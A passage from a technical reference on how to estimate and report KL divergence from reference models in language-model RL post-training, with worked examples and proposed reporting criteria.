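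Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator for whole responses. It still samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the entire vocabulary, whereas k1 uses only the sampled token. It then sums these values across the response. The new estimator has the correct mean, is never negative, and never has a higher variance than k1. On the film reviews it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. The extra computation is small because both models produce the full distributions anyway.

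They also used this method to estimate the gradient of the KL penalty in RL, training 18 models with it and 18 with the ordinary estimator. Of the models with the best combinations of reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new method. So the choice of estimator can change the trained policy as well as the reported KL.

### Samples from an older policy

k1 and k3 have the correct average only if the samples come from π. During RL they often come from π_old, the slightly older snapshot that generated the batch.

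Suppose the snapshot gives the two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the current policy is still at 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over the snapshot's responses gives −0.07 for k1 and 0.82 for k3, while the true KL is 0.368. According to PyTorch's documentation for a function that computes k3, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, an average over tokens from another source is still a non-negative divergence but estimates neither direction of KL.

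The remedy is to weight each sample by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the snapshot was. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out that GRPO's KL term leaves this weight out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, puts it in:

corrected k3 = (π/π_old) · (r − 1 − log r)

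Each probability here is for a single token, given the text before it. In the example, the weights are 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, and the weighted average is again 0.368.

DeepSeek made the change mainly for stability. When the current policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference does, the gradient of ordinary k3 can grow without limit as it pushes that probability back up. These noisy updates accumulated and made the responses worse. The correction also fixes the gradient, because the weight depends on the current policy and differentiating it supplies the term that ordinary k3 omits.

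The correction is incomplete for long responses because it adjusts the probability of the next token, while the preceding text still comes from the snapshot. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same limit for a similar token-level weight. Amini and colleagues weight by the probability ratio of the whole response, which is exact but can be very noisy. If every token in a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely under the current policy, the response's weight is about 21,000.

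This problem affects KL values copied from training logs. Developers can avoid it for a finished model by drawing fresh samples from that model.

### When the estimator becomes a training loss

An estimator of KL can have the right average but the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos show that the gradient of k1 averages zero, so adding k1 to the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. k2 has the correct gradient, even though its average is wrong. k3 has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), whereas papers that use k3 usually state KL(π‖π_ref). These results assume samples drawn from the current policy and treat the whole response as a single choice.

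In practice, this means that two papers with the same reference, reward and β can be training towards different policies. With k3 in the loss, the optimal policy becomes

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where r(x,y) is the reward, as in earlier sections, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the two-response summariser, this policy ends 0.16 nats from the SFT model at β = 1, against 0.11 with the standard formula. At β = 0.25 the order reverses, with 0.86 nats against 1.27. There is therefore no fixed factor for converting one paper's β into the other's.

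For longer responses, token-level losses leave out each token's effect on the KL of later tokens, so they give at best part of the gradient of the whole response's KL. Tang and Munos found such losses in popular open-source libraries and in the pseudocode for GRPO.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with β = 0.5 and found that it stayed closer to the reference with k2 in the loss than with k3. They also report that ProRL uses k2 and DeepSeek-R1 uses k3, so their penalty weights aren't on the same scale.

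Shah and colleagues compared putting the estimator in the loss with the older practice of subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number. For k1, subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics at β = 0.05. The model scored 64.0% on test problems with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. On college physics questions, which were not in the training data, the scores were 50.8% and 42.9%. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every weight tested. The comparisons used the same β, so some of the gap in scores may come from the models ending at different distances from the reference.

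### Per response or per token

The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. If a policy writes 200 tokens at an average of 0.05 nats each, one paper can correctly report 10 nats per response and another 0.05 nats per token.

The average response length is enough to convert between KL per response and KL per token only if "per token" means total KL divided by total tokens. Some papers instead compute the per-token average within each response and then average those values across responses. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.20 nats each and another has 900 tokens at 0.02. The average is 19 nats per response. Dividing total KL by total tokens gives 0.038 nats per token, but averaging the two responses' per-token values gives 0.11. GRPO's objective averages within each response first, which gives a token in a short response more weight than one in a long response.

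Reporting KL per token or per response can also change how methods rank. A method that produces 100-token responses at 0.08 nats per token has a total of 8 nats per response. One that produces 400-token responses at 0.03 nats per token has a total of 12, so it is farther from the reference per response even though it is closer per token. If training makes a model's answers ten times longer, as it may for reasoning models, the total can grow tenfold with no change in the average KL per token.

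The same ambiguity affects the penalty weight β. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains a question-answering model to stay close to a teacher, notes that penalising the summed KL with weight β is the same as penalising the per-token mean with weight β times the response length. A weight of 0.001 on the sum is equivalent to 0.2 on the mean for a 200-token response, and to 5 for a 5,000-token one. Penalising the sum can also push a model towards shorter answers.

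Total KL over a response fits the theory of the reward–KL frontier, which treats a response as a unit, but it suits some methods better than others. Mudgal and colleagues designed their decoder to balance expected reward against KL at each token, then evaluated it on the KL of the whole response. They remark that this evaluation is more favourable to PPO, DPO and IPO, which optimise the whole-response trade-off directly. The choice of measure therefore can't explain their decoder's good results.

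Their bound for decoding in blocks also grows with response length. Choosing the best of four candidates for each 32-token block gives a bound of 4.5 nats for a 200-token response and 8.3 nats for a 400-token one.

### The best-of-n formula

For best-of-n, researchers usually take the KL from the formula used in earlier sections,

log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Many papers have treated this as the exact KL, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that it is only an upper bound.

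The KL of best-of-n from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. To see why, we can rank all possible responses by reward and lay them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability under the reference. Sampling from the reference is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the highest of n such points. The highest point has density n·u^(n−1) at position u, and its KL from the uniform distribution is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. But the user sees only which response's segment the point landed in, not where in the segment. Discarding that information can't increase the KL, so the KL between the response distributions is the same or lower.

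With few possible responses the difference can be large. The paper's example has two equally likely responses, so the true KL can't exceed log 2 however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The two-response summariser behaves in much the same way:

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL from the SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.61 |

The formula is usually accurate for long, varied responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.0005 nats for best-of-16. For best-of-1,000 it is 2 nats, which is too loose to be of much use, although the actual error may be far smaller. The formula is least reliable for short answers and for baselines that give nearly the same response every time. For example, if the highest-reward response has a probability of 1% under the reference,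 the KL cannot exceed 4.6 nats, however large n is.

The paper also offers an estimator based on ε, the reference's probability for the response that best-of-n selected:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The estimate never exceeds the value given by the usual formula. For the summariser at n = 16, it averages 1.46 nats, close to the true KL of 1.44. Based on tens of thousands of random numerical tests, the paper conjectures that the estimate's average is never below the true KL.

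If a chart uses the formula for best-of-n's KL but estimates KL from samples for every other method, it may overstate best-of-n's KL and make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

### Temperature and top-p

Sampling settings change the policy itself. A temperature below 1 sharpens it, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. A researcher can apply these settings when drawing responses, when computing their probabilities, or both. For the policy at 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference at 0.5 each, treating each response as a single token, the results are:

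| Responses drawn with | Probabilities computed with | Average log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | Temperature 1 | 0.368 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | 0.561 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5 | 0.627 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | No top-p | 0.588 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | Top-p of 0.8 | 0.693 |

The second and fourth rows aren't KL divergences, because the responses come from one distribution and the policy's probabilities from another. The third and fifth rows are valid KL divergences, but for a different policy from the first row's.

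Top-p sampling also biases k3. In the last row, the policy never gives the rare response, so r no longer averages 1 over the policy's responses, and k3 comes to 0.193 when the KL is 0.693. If the reference is truncated and the policy isn't, the KL can be infinite.

DeepSeek had a related problem in training, where its snapshots sampled with truncation but the current policy's probabilities covered the full vocabulary. This mismatch destabilised the updates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes storing the set of permitted tokens at each position and applying the same restriction to the current policy. For its measurements, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) simply samples at temperature 1 without top-p, so the two sets of probabilities are directly comparable.

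### The prompt as part of the reference

Changing the prompt can change a model's behavior even when the weights stay the same. In Shah and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 26.3% of the mathematics problems with the chat template and 43.0% without it. RL raised the score to 64.0%, a gain of about 38 points over the starting model with the template or 21 points over the same model without it. The KL from the starting model presumably also depends on how that model is prompted.

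System prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation, raise the same issue. Suppose a system prompt asking for care raises the SFT model's probability of writing a careful summary from 0.20 to 0.40, and the final policy writes a careful summary half the time with or without the prompt. The policy's KL is 0.223 nats against the unprompted SFT model but only 0.020 against the prompted one. Only the second figure shows that the prompt alone could have achieved most of what training did.

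The choice of test prompts also affects the published KL, which is an average over them. If a policy has moved 20 nats on mathematics and 1 nat on ordinary conversation, an even mix of prompts gives 10.5 nats, while a mix with 10% mathematics gives 2.9.

KL on training prompts is the easiest to obtain because training programs often log it. It is likely to be higher than KL on held-out prompts, since training directly raised the probability of particular responses to the training prompts. The gap probably grows when training repeats the same prompts many times, as the Tülu 3 runs did.

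### Two programs, one set of weights

RL systems usually generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights, but they don't compute exactly the same probabilities. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the differences to numerical precision, the low-level routines each engine uses, and the order in which each engine adds numbers. The point at which an engine rounds an intermediate result can also matter.

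The average effect is small, but the difference can be much larger for individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two engines' probabilities for each sampled token and found differences as large as 1.0, which means that one engine gave a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token, because a tiny numerical difference can change which components they use.

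This mismatch sets a noise floor for KL. If a researcher takes the policy's probabilities from the inference engine and the reference's from the training engine, even a model compared with itself gets a KL above zero. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) tracked the KL between the two engines during RL on grade-school mathematics. It stayed above zero throughout with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but was exactly zero with routines that made the engines agree to the last bit. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* reports that switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision, also reduces the mismatch substantially.

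The floor rises with the length of the response. If the mismatch averages 0.0002 nats per token, it adds 0.04 nats to a 200-token summary, which hardly matters on a chart that runs to 10 nats. On a 10,000-token chain of reasoning it adds 2 nats, enough to hide a small difference between two methods. Scoring the responses under both models with the same engine makes a model's KL from itself zero, although the responses still come from the inference engine's slightly different version of the policy.

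## Criteria for comparable KL reports

The criteria below are this reference's proposal, not an established standard. They start from the question a KL figure is meant to answer, because the appropriate baseline depends on that question.

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Which method gets more reward for its KL? | The last checkpoint that all the compared runs share |
| Where might the reward model become unreliable? | The policy that wrote the responses the annotators compared |
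| Which earlier abilities might the model have lost? | The pretrained model, or an earlier released model if the abilities came from post-training |
| Is this training run stable? | The current training reference or the latest sampling snapshot |

A paper may need more than one of these baselines. In the set-up that Ackermann and colleagues describe, the initial policy also generated the responses used to train the reward model, so the first two baselines are the same model. When a team uses a public preference dataset, the two usually differ.

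Falling agreement with a gold reward model or human annotators is better evidence of an unreliable reward model than any KL value. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) logs KL every 50 training steps, along with how often the proxy and gold reward models agree on which of two current responses is better. A team without a gold model could ask annotators to compare a small batch of fresh responses at a few points in training. Teams that report KL as a sign of lost abilities should also report benchmark scores.

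KL from the latest reference belongs in training logs, not on a chart that compares methods.

### What a report should include

The name of the baseline should identify one exact set of weights. "The SFT model" may not do so even within one model family. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models. Three of them went through SFT after RL, starting from a merged RL model, while two others had no RL stage and went through SFT straight after midtraining. "The SFT model" would therefore already include RL training for the first three but not for the other two, and KL measured from it would leave that training out.

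A version number or file hash identifies the weights, and a short code can show their training history. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) labels each checkpoint with S, D and G for SFT, DPO and GRPO, in the order of training, with a subscript for the data mixture at each stage. For example, the model S₀.₅D₁.₀G₀.₃ went through all three stages, with a different mixture at each.

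Authors should measure KL from the common ancestor for every method, including methods that penalised a different KL or none. For example, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the KL penalty to zero in every run and keeps a frozen copy of the initial policy only for measurement. At each checkpoint, the proxy reward model, the gold reward model and the frozen copy all score the same responses to held-out prompts, so reward and KL are measured on the same text.

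Reports should give the KL of each stage beside the total. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) comes close to this. It trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn and gives KL from the starting model after each one. One of its methods, evolution strategies, tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. With this method, KL on arithmetic puzzles was 0.21 after training on the puzzles, then rose to 0.44, 0.54 and 0.55 as the model trained on the other three tasks. The KL of the first stage alone would not have shown this rise.

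Authors should report an absolute reward score for every model, including the starting one, so readers can work out the gain. If they shift or rescale the scores, they should publish the constants.

Whole curves are better than single points, and each curve needs several training runs. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ask for at least three seeds for a claim that RL improved a benchmark score. KL can vary between seeds as much as accuracy does. After the third task in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, KL on chemistry questions averaged 2.5 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

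Using more prompts is no substitute for training more runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of analysis and never counts prompts or sampled responses as independent repetitions of training. Five hundred responses from one policy give a precise figure for that policy, but they don't show how much a second run would differ.

To compare two methods at a KL of 5 nats, authors can read each run's reward at that point on its own curve and then average over runs. If both methods use the same seeds and SFT checkpoints, authors can also take the difference within each pair of runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons because they reduce variance.

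A report can state its measurement details in one line. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL post-training, gives an example, although its purpose is to check whether a faster inference engine has changed a model's output. It specifies the direction of the KL, the unit, the number of prompts, and matched seeds and temperatures. It also counts only tokens that the model generated, which matters a good deal for agents because the policy didn't write the text that tools return. The line should also state the numerical precision, because in one of Verma's checks, switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic changed a near-zero KL enough to reverse the decision that depended on it.

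For a summarisation paper, the line might read:

> We report KL(π‖π_SFT) in nats per response, using a full-vocabulary estimate summed over the generated tokens. We use 500 held-out prompts and sample one response to each at temperature 1, without top-p. Both models use the same prompt template and inference engine, with BF16 weights and 64-bit sums. The results cover three training runs.

### A model table

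A triangular table can hold most of these figures, with a row for each model and a KL column for each earlier checkpoint. The example below uses the normal-reward model from the discussion of shifted baselines, where the KL between two policies is half the sum of the squared differences in their mean reward and mean style score. SFT changes only the style, and DPO and RL each add 1 to the mean reward. The last row is a rival pipeline that skips DPO and loses half of SFT's change in style.

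| Model | Mean reward | KL from pretrained | KL from SFT | KL from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 0 | | |
| SFT | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | |
| SFT, DPO | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| SFT, RL (rival) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |

The two finished models have the same reward. If each paper measured KL only from the start of its own RL run, the figures would be 0.5 and 2.5 nats, and the pipeline with DPO would seem five times as efficient. The SFT column gives the fair comparison, with KLs of 2.0 and 2.5 nats. The order reverses in the pretrained column, as it did for Methods P and Q, and a reader who sees both columns can tell that the two pipelines differ in what they did to SFT's changes. The KLs for the stages of the first pipeline again sum to less than the total, 3.0 nats instead of 4.0.

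A table for real models would add the spread over training runs to each cell. The rival has a dash because it doesn't descend from the DPO model.

Outsiders could already fill in such a table for the four released stages of OLMo 2 that *I've Seen How This Goes* sampled, as long as they used the same prompt format for every stage.

### Hard cases

When the reference model changes during training, KL should still be measured against the checkpoint where the run began. The report should also give the number of times the reference was reset and the penalty weight in each round. If the reference is a running average of recent weights, the team may never have saved it, in which case the starting checkpoint is the only baseline others can reproduce.

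Merged models, which combine the weights of several trained models, can have more than one parent. If all the parents came from one checkpoint, that checkpoint is the baseline. Otherwise the report should give KL from each parent. A weighted average of those figures has a precise meaning, as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves. With weights αᵢ that sum to one,

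Σ αᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ) = KL(π‖π_mix) − log C

π_mix gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the parents' probabilities for it, each raised to the power αᵢ. C is the sum of these products over all responses. It doesn't depend on π, so the average KL ranks policies with the same parents exactly as KL from π_mix would. The level of the average is harder to interpret because part of it comes from disagreement between the parents. If one parent writes the careful summary with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8, C is 0.8 at equal weights, and no policy can have an average KL below 0.22 nats.

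A distilled model's KL can be measured from its own starting weights or from its teacher. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the KL between student and teacher fell from 0.142 to 0.103 between two checkpoints of the student's SFT, while the student presumably moved away from its starting weights. KL from the starting weights belongs in the triangular table, while KL from the teacher needs a separate column that labels it as a measure of imitation.

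KL is hard to compute between models with different tokenisers. It is still defined, because both models assign probabilities to the same text, but a model can usually produce one text through several token sequences. Suppose a policy can produce a response through one sequence with probability 0.08 and another with probability 0.02, for a total of 0.10. A researcher who scores only the first sequence gets a log-probability that is 0.22 nats too low. This lowers the KL estimate, while the same mistake when scoring the reference model raises it, so the net error can have either sign. Reports should label such figures "approximate" and give them in nats per response or per byte.

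Models with no common ancestor should each get their own table. Readers can compare their rewards and benchmark scores on the same prompts, but not their KLs.

If a model's weights are closed, only the developer can fill in the table, unless its interface returns log-probabilities from the earlier checkpoints for text that users supply. Publishing a few KL values reveals very little about how to build the model. For details that developers can't safely publish, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) suggests private disclosure to auditors. If a developer still objects to publishing KL values, an auditor with access to the checkpoints could compute them independently.

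### When to make no claim at a fixed KL

Some results can't support the claim that method A gets more reward than method B at the same KL. The clearest cases are runs without a common ancestor and KL values that differ in direction, unit or prompts. Results also can't support the claim when the two methods' KL ranges don't overlap. If one method covers 1 to 5 nats and the other 10 to 30, they were never measured at the same KL.

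Differences smaller than the spread between training runs don't support a ranking, and neither do KL differences smaller than the mismatch between inference and training engines. If the curves cross, the report should give the range in which its claim holds. If a handful of responses account for most of the KL, any comparison needs more samples.

Best-of-n is a partial exception to the rule about matching estimators, because its usual formula can only overstate its KL. If best-of-n still performs better when its KL is calculated with that formula, using its exact KL would not reverse the result.

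A chart of proxy reward against KL supports claims only about proxy reward. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, even a large gain in proxy reward can bring no gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues also warned that KL doesn't show whether best-of-n or RL applied more optimisation.

### What existing checklists cover

There is plenty of guidance on reporting RL results, but little of it concerns KL. Casper, Davies and colleagues list what RLHF developers should disclose, including how they chose annotators, what loss function they used for the reward model, and how they evaluated the policy. Their list doesn't include the reference model or KL. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give general advice on variation between runs, hypothesis tests and tuning.

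A conference checklist reprinted in *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) has items on hyperparameters and error bars. An author could satisfy the hyperparameter item by reporting β without naming the reference model used to compute the published KL.

Tu and colleagues set a stricter minimum standard for RL with checkable answers, which requires equal sampling budgets, measures of calibration, and tests for benchmark questions that leaked into training. They describe a KL penalty towards the "base policy" as typical of such training, but their standard has no requirement about KL. Neither does the twelve-question checklist in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The textbook treats a jump in KL as a symptom of unstable PPO.

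Verma's run manifest, a file that accompanies every checkpoint and reported number, comes closest. It records the exact model version, the KL estimator, the penalty weight, and whether the penalty goes into the reward or the loss, but not the reference checkpoint. This gap affects another of Verma's rules, which blocks a model's release if its KL from "reference" is above a ceiling set from earlier stable runs. With a ceiling of 1 nat, the final model in the table above would pass if the reference were the DPO model and fail if it were the SFT model. Adding the reference checkpoint to the manifest would remove the ambiguity.

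### What it would cost

Meeting these criteria takes little computation, so it isn't too much work even for a figure that many papers mention only in passing. Lambert shows in a short code example that the basic estimate requires only the log-probabilities that each model assigns to the generated tokens. Each extra baseline therefore requires one forward pass over responses that the team has already sampled.

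Filling in the triangle for four checkpoints requires three sets of responses, one each from the SFT, DPO and RL models. Each model scores its own set, as does every earlier checkpoint, which makes nine passes. With 500 responses of 1,000 tokens per set, the nine passes process 4.5 million tokens. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. One H100 GPU running at 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about three minutes, not counting the time to load the models and generate the responses.

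Measured times also suggest that scoring responses with an earlier checkpoint takes little time. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics runs, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. An update includes a forward pass and a slower backward pass, so scoring the batch with an earlier checkpoint of the same size should add less than 1% to the generation time. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* reports that the full-vocabulary estimator adds negligible overhead. In Amini and colleagues' film-review test, about 500 responses were enough for a precise KL estimate.

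Repeated training runs are the expensive part, since using three seeds triples the training cost. A developer may not be able to afford this for a very large model. In that case, the developer can estimate the spread across seeds with smaller models, report the large run as a single run, and avoid ranking methods based on it.

Tu and colleagues concede that their standard raises costs, but defend it as necessary when results are used to justify deployment. In their re-evaluations, a small model called Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on a mathematics competition under the standardised set-up, compared with a published score of 46.7%. They caution that differences in metrics and decoding explain part of such gaps, which is a reason to report those settings. Nobody has run a similar audit for KL.

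If a team does only one thing on this list, it should name the exact baseline checkpoint. This takes one line of text, and if the weights are public, others can compute the missing columns.
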